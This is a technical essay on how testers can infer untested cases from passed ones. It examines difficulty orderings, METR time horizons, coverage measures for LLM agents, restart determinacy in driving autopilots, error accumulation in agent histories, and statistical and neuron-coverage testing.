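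Here, passing a hard task is evidence that an agent will pass an easy one, because it raises the estimate of the agent's ability. Suppose a tester thinks an agent's ability is equally likely to be 2 or −1. The expected success rate on the easy task is then 57%. If the agent passes the hard task once, an ability of 2 becomes much more likely, and the expected rate rises to 84%. Further passes on hard tasks would raise it towards 88% but never beyond, because an agent of ability 2 still fails the easy task 12% of the time.

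However, the formula assumes the condition the tester wants to establish, that the risk of failure does not rise as a test gets easier. Because β is positive, every agent's success falls as difficulty rises, and all agents rank the tasks identically. Citing a fitted Rasch model as evidence for the condition is therefore circular, and the tester has to check whether real agents meet it.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a model to results from 26 AIs on 228 software tasks. The model predicts an AI's success rate on a task from one number for the AI's ability and one for the task's difficulty. These two numbers did not fully account for the results, so Nguyen and Fithian added a term that lets an AI's success rate on a particular task differ from the prediction. With that term, an AI can have a lower success rate on a task rated easier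 than on one rated harder, which the two numbers alone would never predict.

Departures from the difficulty order may be largest for strong new models, which are usually the ones a tester has to judge. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) estimated difficulty from 12 models on commonsense trick questions like the one in its title, where the obvious answer overlooks that the car has to be at the car wash too. It also compared which questions each model failed. The five most similar pairs were all made up of weaker, open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. An order based mainly on older and weaker models can therefore be a poor guide to a strong new one.

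How natural a question sounded also had almost no correlation with its estimated difficulty (r = −0.059), so the researchers could not judge difficulty from the wording. A tester who writes a new task cannot place it in the order until several models have attempted it.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its scale of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, skilled professionals attempt the work, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. A curve fitted to the results predicts its success from the length of the task:

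P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time and β determines how steeply success falls. The value h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. For any other success rate p, METR (2026) calculates the horizon as

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. If β were 1, its horizon would be 34 minutes at 80% success and under a minute and a half at 99%. A tester who wants to count easy tasks as passed needs a success rate like 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

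Horizons have grown quickly since. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The fitted curve assumes that success falls with human time at a steady rate on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the steady rate but still assumed that average success never rises with human time. Their fit therefore can't reveal a range in which longer tasks are easier for AI.

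It did show that difficulty for AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that passes a 30-minute task has therefore passed something about as hard, for an AI, as a typical 3-minute task. Passing the longer task gives it no margin on the shorter one, whereas the automotive method relies on the harder test leaving less room for error.

Even where the trend is steep, it describes groups of tasks rather than individual ones. METR reports that on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. A 50% success rate at that length mostly reflects a mixture of tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across their data. If task length alone determined each AI's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated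 runs would have been all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

Suppose an agent always passes 95 of 100 five-minute tasks and always fails the other five. It also always passes 50 of 100 two-hour tasks and always fails the rest. Its success rate falls with task length, consistent with the trend. If a tester picks a short task at random, the agent has a 95% chance of passing it. But a particular short task that a user needs done may be among the five it always fails, and the tester can't identify those five from passes on two-hour tasks, however many there are.

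Passing a long task is evidence that an agent can do the task's short steps, such as opening a file or running a program, in the situations where they came up. The same step may go differently from another starting point, as with the sub-tasks of a drive.

The position of a single agent or task on the scale is also less certain than the trend. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the human times come from experts, used where timed attempts gave no valid figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved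 during 2025. One of the main researchers behind the original work agrees, in a January note for METR (2026), that many people overstate its precision.

Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a much weaker guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated poorly with AI success in video understanding. They also cite a separate 2026 study that found a similar result across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A tester who wanted to rank the office tasks by human working time would first have to show that the ranking predicts AI success on them.

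### Counting what the tests have reached

Even if testers can't reliably order tests by difficulty, they can still record which situations they have tried. In driving, the operational design domain sets the limits of what needs testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems generally. It calls for tests that cover all the essential scenarios in the original design, since nobody can list every situation.

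The profiles for financial agents are close to such a domain for language-model agents. They require routine and difficult tasks within the agent's scope, cases at the edge of that scope or outside it, and attempts to provoke forbidden actions. Tests should also include tool failures, outdated data, conflicting instructions and instructions hidden in outside documents. A coverage record lists the conditions, actions and safeguards that have been tested and shows which have not.

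Other designs derive the list from the agent's structure. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) draws a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. Its edges show which tools each agent may use and which other agents it may delegate work to. The graph determines what the tests must cover, and a language model proposes a scenario for each item. Conventional code then checks that the scenario fits the workflow and would leave observable evidence that the item was exercised.

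*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) builds a workflow graph without access to the agent's internals. It measures coverage as the share of the agent's documented behaviours that valid tests reach. Because the agents contained few real faults, the researchers planted faults in recorded conversations and in the agents to see whether the tests would detect them.

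*AgentAssay* (2026) combines five kinds of coverage into one score. One is the share of the intended language models that testers have tried with the agent, because the same agent can behave very differently with a different model. The score is the geometric mean of the five values (the fifth root of their product), so it is zero if any of them is zero. If four kinds are complete but the tester has tried only one of four intended models, the score is 0.25^(1/5), or about 0.76, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary average.

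Existing tests leave much of an agent untested, even in the parts that ordinary branch coverage can measure. An agent's harness is the conventional program that passes information to the language model and runs the tools it calls. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the conditions in harness code that depend on the model's output. Existing tests fully covered 14 of the 98 conditions that control the order of the agent's work, and never reached 62 of them. They fully covered 9 of 51 conditions for error recovery and 15 of 30 for policy enforcement, the highest share.

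These scores count what a test has reached, with no estimate of what remains untested. In the office example, two tests could cover the booking tool, the screen filter and the final confirmation but still miss the fault if both rooms happened to be large. The model's choice of room isn't a branch in the harness, so branch coverage wouldn't show that nobody had tested whether the agent counts seats.

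### Comparing two versions of an agent's task

Metamorphic testing looks for such faults by comparing runs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) writes a metamorphic relation between two inputs and their outputs as

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If two inputs are related in a certain way, their outputs must be too. For example, if two sentences mean the same thing, a model should classify them identically.

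An agent's text can differ between two equally good runs, so *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the environment instead. Two wordings of the same request should both end with the meeting booked, whatever steps the agent takes. For the room booking, 25 different slots are correct and a harmless rewording might lead the agent to a different one, so comparing verdicts avoids the false alarm that comparing final states would cause.

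Tests can also be ordered by inclusion. If x₂ is x₁ with one requirement removed, an agent that passes x₁ should also pass x₂. Eniser and colleagues' tool already uses this relation for game-playing policies. A tester would delete the requirement for a screen from the instruction, run the agent again and find it booking the room for four.

This use of the order doesn't require human timings or results from other models. But to find the fault, the tester has to run the easier versions, which the automotive inference was meant to make unnecessary.

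## Reusing one passed test for every state along its path

The automotive method can also use one passed test to count others as passed, without comparing harder and easier tests. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes for a stationary lorry 50 m ahead and stops just short of it. While braking, it slows to 15 m/s about 20 m from the lorry. A test that starts in that state looks redundant because the car has just stopped safely from it. The tester therefore counts that test as passed, along with tests that start from every other combination of speed and distance the car passed through.

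Reusing a passed test for every state along its path requires determinacy, the property that a restarted system carries on as before. None of the eight autopilots that Li and colleagues tested has this property for both braking and accelerating.

### One uninterrupted run or two shorter ones

In July 2025, Li and colleagues defined determinacy with an equation. Let pol be the function that turns a test case into the ego vehicle's sequence of states. An autopilot is determinate if, for every step i,

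pol(q₀, s₀ … sₙ) = pol(q₀, s₀ … sᵢ₋₁) followed by pol(qᵢ, sᵢ … sₙ),

where qᵢ is the state the ego vehicle has reached by step i. The left side is one uninterrupted run. On the right, the tester stops the run at step i and starts a new one from there.

The equation holds if the autopilot computes each state from the current one alone, so that qᵢ₊₁ = π(qᵢ, sᵢ) for some fixed function π. The restarted run applies the same function to the same inputs, so if the whole run was safe and reached its goal, the restarted part is also safe and reaches the goal. The oracle must also be able to judge that part separately. For example, if a rule requires a stop before a junction, a run that starts beyond the stop line can't show whether the car obeyed it.

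Determinacy differs from determinism. A deterministic autopilot does the same thing whenever the tester repeats a test, while a determinate one may choose between waiting and going, as long as it carries out its choice consistently. In 2024, Li and colleagues removed the randomness from four modular autopilots, but three still braked differently when restarted partway through a test. Repeating the test from the beginning can't reveal this, because it repeats everything that led up to the later states.

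### Braking at a constant rate

A car that always brakes at the same rate b is determinate. If it starts at speed v, its speed after x metres is VB(v, x) = √(v² − 2bx). If the tester restarts it there and it brakes for another y metres, its speed is

VB(VB(v, x), y) = √((v² − 2bx) − 2by) = VB(v, x + y),

the same as without the restart. At 5 m/s², for example, a car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. It slows to 15 m/s in the first 17.5 m and stops in the remaining 22.5 m, which is also what it needs when it starts at 15 m/s. A braking rate that depends only on the current speed works too.

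### What the autopilots did after a restart

The 2024 measurements compare two ways of stopping from 15 m/s. In one, the car has already slowed down from 20 m/s. In the other, the test starts at 15 m/s.

| Autopilot | Distance from 15 m/s to a stop, after slowing from 20 m/s | Distance when the test starts at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.4 m | 31.7 m |
| Autoware | 23.6 m | 29.8 m |
| Carla | 13.8 m | 15.8 m |

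Only LGSVL needed the same distance both ways. Li and colleagues attribute the differences to braking rates that depend on both speed and the time since braking began. Apollo, for example, takes 1.5 seconds to reach full braking, so a car that has slowed from 20 m/s is already braking fully when it passes 15 m/s. A car that starts at 15 m/s travels about 20 m while its braking builds up, so it would hit the lorry at about 10 m/s. With full braking from the start, it would have stopped in under 19 m.

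Apollo therefore passes the test from 20 m/s but can't pass the one from 15 m/s with the lorry 20.4 m away. That test is too hard to be fair under the method's own rule, which requires at least the braking distance B(v) in front of the car. Reusing the first run would still record it as passed. The same situation can occur on a real road, for example when an obstacle comes into view 20 m ahead of a car that hasn't begun to brake.

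With more room, the test would not have revealed the problem. If Apollo brakes in the same way for a lorry 70 m away, it has 40.4 m left when it reaches 15 m/s. A fresh start at that speed needs only 31.7 m, so the reused pass is correct. Tests near the limit are most likely to make this inference fail, and the automotive method selects such tests by design.

The July 2025 paper reports larger differences at higher speeds. Apollo needs 26.0 m more to stop, and Autoware 22.1 m more, when it starts at 27.5 m/s than when it has already slowed to that speed from 30 m/s. Apollo's published braking limits would give a difference of only about 19 m, so the exact figure is uncertain.

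The same fault appears when the autopilot accelerates. In one run at a yield sign, the Carla autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, 11.05 m before the crossing, with another car 27.6 m away. The autopilot crossed safely. After the first 2.7 m of that run, it was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the other car was 20.75 m away. When Li and colleagues started a new test from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the other car.

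Seven of the eight autopilots failed the check for braking, and all eight failed it for accelerating, so the failure is not limited to learned systems. It also affects merges and crossings, since manoeuvres consist largely of braking and accelerating.

Li and colleagues' January 2025 tables show how large the effect is in the end-to-end systems. From a standstill, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive reach 2.3 m/s after 1 m and 3.7 m/s after 2 m. When they start at 3.0 m/s, they also reach 3.7 m/s after 1 m, although they began that metre faster than the second metre of the run from a standstill. MILE needs 2.4 m to stop from either 5 m/s or 4 m/s. When it brakes from 5 m/s, it has already used part of the 2.4 m by the time it slows to 4 m/s, so it stops in less distance from that point than it does when a test starts at 4 m/s.

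### State that the tester's description leaves out

Position and speed don't fully describe a car that is already braking. Its next action also depends on hidden state, which is information the system carries from one step to the next but the test case leaves out. This information can take several forms:

- In Apollo, it includes the time since braking began.
- InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive use a PID controller, a conventional kind that normally adds up past differences between the target and the actual value.
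- A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers and updates it at each step. MILE, InterFuser and Transfuser all contain recurrent units. A unit that only links the points of one planned trajectory carries nothing over to the next camera frame.
- Some networks receive several past camera frames along with the current one.
- An agent built on a language model receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier actions.

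A fresh start usually resets this information. The three end-to-end systems with PID controllers accelerate alike despite having different networks, so the networks probably did not cause the change in acceleration after a restart.

The inference works again if the starting state includes the hidden state m. Each step then has the form

(qᵢ₊₁, mᵢ₊₁) = π(qᵢ, mᵢ, sᵢ),

and the earlier argument applies to q and m together. If Apollo starts at 15 m/s with its braking already at full strength, it should again stop in 20.4 m. A tester can check whether m is complete by saving it during a run, restarting from it and comparing the two endings. For end-to-end systems, this takes several runs of each kind, since their sensor data varies.

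Including m means the tester needs access to the software's internal variables, which a test based only on the car's behavior doesn't require. Each passed test also covers fewer states. Apollo's run from 20 m/s now covers a car at 15 m/s that is already braking hard, but a car at the same speed and distance that hasn't begun to brake needs its own test.

For braking, testers could limit the extra testing by always starting with no braking, which is the worst case when an obstacle is ahead. A pass would then also cover cars that are already braking, provided that already braking never makes the autopilot do worse. This assumption is a form of rationality, so the reduction in testing now depends on both properties.

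When a recurrent network has hundreds of numbers in its memory, nobody knows which values are worst, and values the tester invents may never occur in use. So the tester has to collect them from real runs, as Yalcinkaya and colleagues did with the states in which one stage of a drive ends and the next begins.

### When the hidden state is a conversation

Language-model agents usually choose each action based on the model's context, a text record of everything that has happened so far. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this context as the agent's state. The text is easy to save, so a tester can copy it, along with the files and web pages the agent was working on, and restart the agent from the copies.

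Even an exact copy of an agent's state doesn't determine what happens next. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the whole history as the state and notes that two samples from the same state can differ in meaning. Determinacy can then hold only for probabilities, meaning that a restarted agent has the same chance of each continuation as the original.

A single pass is therefore weak evidence about the states along its path. Suppose an agent booking a meeting room has misread the date, and it notices this kind of mistake half the time. A run in which it notices will pass, but about half of the restarts from just after the misreading will fail. The tester has to restart from that state many times to discover the failure rate.

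Restarting an agent without its history changes the test, even if the agent can still look up the facts. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) removed earlier results from an agent's prompt but left it a statistical tool that could still learn from them. The agent explored more, with mixed effects on its performance, so an empty history doesn't always make the test easier.

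### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's own mistakes affect its later steps. They gave models a list of words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The model needed no plan, and only the latest total from its past answers mattered.

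All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the share of faultless runs would fall to half only after about 69 turns.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They marked an answer correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, so an error carried over from that total didn't count against it. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose.

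Larger models performed better with a long history, but only if it was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too did worse as errors increased. Telling models to check their earlier answers didn't reliably help, partly because the checks filled up the context.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for success may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the history no longer contained their earlier reasoning. Many newer agents also reason before acting, so the results for models without reasoning may overstate the problem today.

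More recent evidence comes from agents doing simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and added one to three failed actions, with their error messages, to the history. The failed actions changed nothing in the simulated house, and the agent had as many actions left as before. For comparison, the researchers added neutral turns of the same length.

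| Turns added | Fall in success rate with failed actions | Fall in success rate with neutral turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 to 4.7 points | 0.9 to 2.3 points |
| 2 | 5.7 to 6.0 points | 3.0 to 3.8 points |
| 3 | 8.2 to 8.8 points | 5.6 to 5.9 points |

Adding three turns lowered success mostly by making the history longer. The failures themselves lowered it by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points, but this effect did not grow steadily with the number of failures. Removing one real failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, although this also shortened the text.

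These effects are much smaller than the difference between ordinary runs with few and many failed actions. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40.1% of runs without failed actions, but in only 6.7% of those where failed actions and their messages made up at least 40% of the history. Hard tasks probably explain much of that gap, because they cause both failed actions and failed runs. Still, a tester who saved only the state of the house would give the same verdict to situations whose success rates differ by up to nearly nine percentage points.

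Mistakes can also remain in the agent's work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse a faulty table, a wrong assumption or a partly edited program as if it were correct. The final result can then be consistent with the earlier steps but wrong. Restarting such an agent with clean files removes the fault from the test.

It is hard to say how many failures in practice come from an agent's own history. Sinha and colleagues manually reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop resembled this effect. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

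An agent's history can contain errors more often than not. In *ReflectPO* (2026), a judge model found at least one error in 79% of Qwen3-8B's runs on one set of multi-turn tasks and in 96% on another. Recovery from these errors was limited.

Reusing passed runs therefore gives a biased sample of states. Passed runs are likely to contain fewer errors than failed ones, so they leave out many of the histories most likely to cause trouble. A tester can correct for this by also restarting from states saved during failed runs, or by adding errors to the history as Wang and colleagues did.

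### Giving the agent less history

Another option is to shrink the hidden state. Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, and its accuracy improved as they shortened this window. A tester then has to restore only those turns. This works for the running total because the latest total contains everything the model needs from its past answers. But an agent searching a house may need to know which cupboard it opened thirty turns ago.

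*From History to State* (2026) replaces most of the agent's history with a short record of facts, such as which places it has checked. At each step, the agent receives its goal, this record, the current observation and the previous step. If the tester restores these inputs and the state of the house, a restarted agent has the same chance of each continuation as one that never stopped. This holds even if the record leaves out something important, because the original agent didn't have that information either. The omission may, however, make the agent fail more often, for example by searching the same cupboard twice.

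## How many tests coverage requires with and without the inference

*Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) reports that one simulated driving test takes several minutes. At five minutes per test, one computer can run about 2,000 tests a week. Whether that is enough depends largely on how many other results a tester can infer from each test that passes.

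### Finding the boundary on a grid

Suppose the ego vehicle always starts a merge from the same position at the same speed. A tester chooses 12 distances for the arriving car and 14 for the stationary car beyond the merge, which makes 168 possible tests. The tester wants to know in which tests the ego vehicle safely merges before the arriving car.

If the system is rational, a short search will do. The tester starts with the arriving car at its farthest distance and the stationary car at its nearest:

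- If the ego vehicle merges first safely, it would also do so with the stationary car farther away. That settles every remaining test at this distance of the arriving car, so the tester moves the arriving car one step nearer.
- If it doesn't, it wouldn't with the arriving car nearer either. That settles every remaining test at this distance of the stationary car, so the tester moves the stationary car one step farther away.

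Each test settles a whole row or column of the grid, so the search ends after at most 12 + 14 − 1 = 25 tests. No search can guarantee finishing in fewer than 24, because the boundary has about 9.7 million possible shapes and 23 yes-or-no results can distinguish only about 8.4 million.

The boundary doesn't show whether the ego vehicle waits safely or crashes on its other side. But the search mostly stays close to the boundary, so it would often catch a car that goes slightly too early, which was the most common failure among the eight autopilots.

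A tester who has calculated the hardest passable test needs only that test and a few around it, since the calculation is inexact.

Without rationality, the tester has to run all 168 tests. If behaviour varies and each test needs five runs, that makes 840 runs, or 70 hours. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% in every test, the tester needs about 300 runs of each without a failure, or 50,400 in all, which would take 175 days.

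The short search also needs repeated runs because behaviour varies, but only 25 tests have to be repeated instead of 168. If a single run gives a misleading result 2% of the time, all 25 results are correct only about 60% of the time, and one wrong result can misplace a whole row.

### What each assumption saves

Li and colleagues describe a test defined by four numbers: the ego vehicle's distance and speed, the arriving car's distance, and the stationary car's distance. With 20 values for each, there are 160,000 tests. The table shows how many of these a tester has to run under increasingly strong assumptions.

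| What the tester assumes | Tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 160,000 |
| Rationality, with a search for each boundary | up to 15,600 |
| Rationality, with the hardest passable tests calculated | 400 |
| Determinacy as well | 20 |
| Consistent behaviour between neighbouring speeds as well | 5, for four speed intervals |

The search has to cover 400 starting states of the ego vehicle, and each takes up to 20 + 20 − 1 = 39 tests. More generally, d parameters with k values each give kᵈ tests. Searching two of them at a time takes at most

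(2k − 1) × kᵈ⁻²

tests. That is a saving of about k/2, or roughly tenfold here, however many parameters there are. The order alone therefore doesn't stop the number of tests from growing exponentially with d. The much larger saving comes from calculating where the boundary should be, which requires the car's braking and acceleration functions. A tester of web agents has no such functions and could hope only for the smaller saving.

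Determinacy reduces 400 tests to 20 because the tester runs each starting speed only from the greatest distance and counts the states along the way as passed. But 20 tests are too few. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² from a standstill 60 m before the merge is moving at about 14 m/s when it is 10 m away. None of the 20 accelerating runs would include a car stopped 10 m before the merge, so that state needs its own test.

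### Testing a few speeds instead of all of them

The last row of the table comes from a method in Li and colleagues' July 2025 paper. They divide the range of starting speeds into intervals and test only the speeds at the ends of each interval.

In an example crossing, the ego vehicle must travel 30 m to clear the junction. It accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s², and the arriving car drives at 20 m/s.

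| Starting speed | Time to clear the junction | Arriving car must be at least | Stationary car must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.5 s | 70 m away | 14.5 m beyond |
| 7 m/s | 3.0 s | 60 m away | 17 m beyond |
| 10 m/s | 2.4 s | 48 m away | 22 m beyond |

If the ego vehicle starts more slowly, it takes longer to clear the junction, so the arriving car has to be farther away. If it starts faster, it leaves the junction faster and needs more room to stop. For any starting speed between 5 and 10 m/s, it is therefore enough to use the arriving car's distance at 5 m/s (70 m) and the stationary car's distance at 10 m/s (22 m). This works for any ego vehicle whose braking distance increases with speed and which, when it starts faster, clears the junction no later and at no lower a speed.

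The rule leaves out some passable tests. At 7 m/s, the ego vehicle could go ahead of a car 65 m away, but the rule covers only cars at 70 m or more. Li and colleagues plot the tests on a plane with the two distances as axes, and define coverage as

covered area / (covered area + passable area left out).

Suppose the tester considers arriving cars up to 150 m away and stationary cars up to 60 m beyond the junction. The coverage ratio for a start at 7 m/s is then 78%. Testing at 6 and 8 m/s instead of 5 and 10 raises it to 91%. But so does doubling both maximum distances, which adds only easy tests and no new evidence. A coverage ratio therefore means little unless the tester states the range of distances.

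The ratio also includes results that nobody has observed. Li and colleagues define it for rational and determinate autopilots, and for any other autopilot the covered area may contain failures. Transfuser, for example, could have a high ratio even though the covered area includes its repeated crashes with the stationary car at 440 m.

Even rationality and determinacy don't fully justify the method. Li and colleagues infer that a car that passes at both ends of a speed interval also passes in between. But their order compares only tests with the same starting speed, so a rational car could pass at 5 and 10 m/s and still choose badly at 7 m/s. The calculation shows only that the car has a safe response at 7 m/s. The method also assumes that the car chooses that response, which the tester would have to check separately.

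### Coverage without inferring passes

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviews 86 papers and lists coverage and the explosion in the number of scenarios among the field's open problems. Testers who can't rely on the inferences still have ways to spread a limited number of tests.

Combinatorial coverage, or t-way coverage, requires every combination of values of any t parameters to appear in at least one test. For four parameters with 20 values each, 400 tests can cover every pair of values and 8,000 can cover every triple. For ten yes-or-no conditions, six tests can cover every pair, while testing every full combination would take 1,024.

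Pairwise tests always trigger a fault that occurs whenever two parameters have particular values, regardless of the others. But a collision at a merge usually depends on all the distances and speeds together, and 400 tests include only one in 400 of those combinations. Pairwise coverage is therefore better suited to conditions such as rain, darkness and type of road. Li and colleagues describe methods that use combinatorial testing this way, to put together road layouts and traffic patterns.

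Scenario-class coverage starts from recorded drives. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) write each feature of a situation as a logical formula, such as "the ego vehicle turns left" or "a pedestrian crosses". A program checks which formulas are true for each segment of a drive, and the combination determines the segment's class. With n independent features, there are 2ⁿ classes. A tree of features excludes impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a single-lane road.

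In the paper's example, the ego vehicle turns left at a T-junction with oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing. Each of these three features can be present or absent, which gives eight classes. The recording contains one class, so coverage is 12.5%, and the tester gets a list of the seven missing classes. With 20 independent features, there would be more than a million classes.

One example is enough to cover a class. Left turns with an oncoming car 20 m away and 150 m away can belong to the same class, so full class coverage can still leave the close case untested. The method shows which classes a set of tests is missing, but it doesn't justify counting the rest of a class as passed because one example passed.

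Giamattei and colleagues replace the difficulty order with a learned model of causes. Their tool, CART, uses earlier tests to estimate how each input affects the outcome. It then predicts the outcomes of new tests and runs only those most likely to expose a failure. It found more safety violations than existing search methods, and did so more efficiently. The predictions are a good guide to where to look for failures, but counting predicted passes as real ones would depend on the model being right about untested situations.

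### Estimating how often the car fails

Statistical testing avoids the need to cover every situation by sampling situations at the rate at which they occur. If the car fails with probability p in each run, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

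Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this formula and related ones to driving on American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They calculated how long a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive, day and night, at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
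| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about 1.09 | 8.8 billion miles | 400 years |
| The death rate is lower than that of human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | over 11 billion miles | about 500 years |

In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. Less severe events take fewer miles to test, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

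Li and colleagues put the required reliability at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Demonstrating that rate directly takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of driving. Ten thousand simulators running in real time would need more than three years, and a software update could restart the count. For comparison, Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human driving equals about 27 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at 25 miles per hour.

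### Making rare failures less rare

Most ordinary driving is uneventful, so most of a random sample reveals little. Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be how often situation x occurs on the road, and q(x) how often the tester draws it. The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × fail(xᵢ),

where fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

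Suppose one merge in 1,000 is very close, and the car fails 1% of close merges and never fails the others. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures. A tester who samples merges as they occur needs about 9.6 million runs to see that many, but one who samples only close merges needs about 9,600 and can divide the failure rate they measure by 1,000 to get the overall rate.

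The gain can be large in practice too. When Corso and colleagues steered the other cars towards a collision, about 200 times as many simulations ended in a crash. To estimate a real-world failure rate from these crashes, a tester still has to weight each one by how likely it was to happen without steering.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the car in the example also failed one in 100,000 of the other merges, its real failure rate would be nearly twice as high, and the tester who drew only close merges would not detect the difference. Concentrating on hard tests relies on a weaker form of rationality, in which easy situations contribute little to the total failure rate. A safer design also draws some easy situations, but a rare failure among them then has a very large weight and makes the estimate less precise.

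Subset simulation, which Li and colleagues also describe, divides a rare failure into a series of more common steps. A tester might first estimate how often two cars come within 10 m of each other, then how often those pairs come within 5 m, and so on down to a collision. Multiplying these proportions gives the probability of a crash, so six steps with a probability of 0.1 each give one in a million. If the runs were independent, 1,000 per step (6,000 in total) would estimate this probability to within about 23% (one standard error). Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same precision.

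The tester generates each new set of runs by slightly changing those that came closest to failure, so it works best when near misses lead to crashes. Several of Apollo's failed lane changes were software failures, and there is no reason to expect those to become more common as the gap between two cars shrinks.

### Coverage inside a network

Testing one branch of an ordinary program gives at least some evidence about every input that the branch handles. Branch coverage doesn't work for a neural network, so researchers have looked for a substitute in its neurons, the small units whose outputs feed into the next layer.

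Neuron coverage, introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a network of six neurons. The same test covers four of them (67%) at a threshold of 0 and one (17%) at a threshold of 0.75.

Another, more basic problem with comparing neurons to branches is that two images can activate the same neurons but lead to different steering commands, because the output depends on how strongly each neuron responds. Covering a neuron once therefore gives little evidence of how the system will steer on the next image that activates it.

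Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks, including two that steer a car from camera images. They tested whether sets with higher neuron coverage contained more successful adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an error. Only 2 of 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

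Earlier successes with structural coverage may have come mainly from the search for adversarial examples that accompanied it, according to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). In experiments on four datasets, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that measuring the variety of test images was far better than counting neurons at indicating which sets of tests would reveal faults.

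Researchers have nevertheless kept proposing new neuron criteria, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many of them. One of the most prominent, NLC, measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite.

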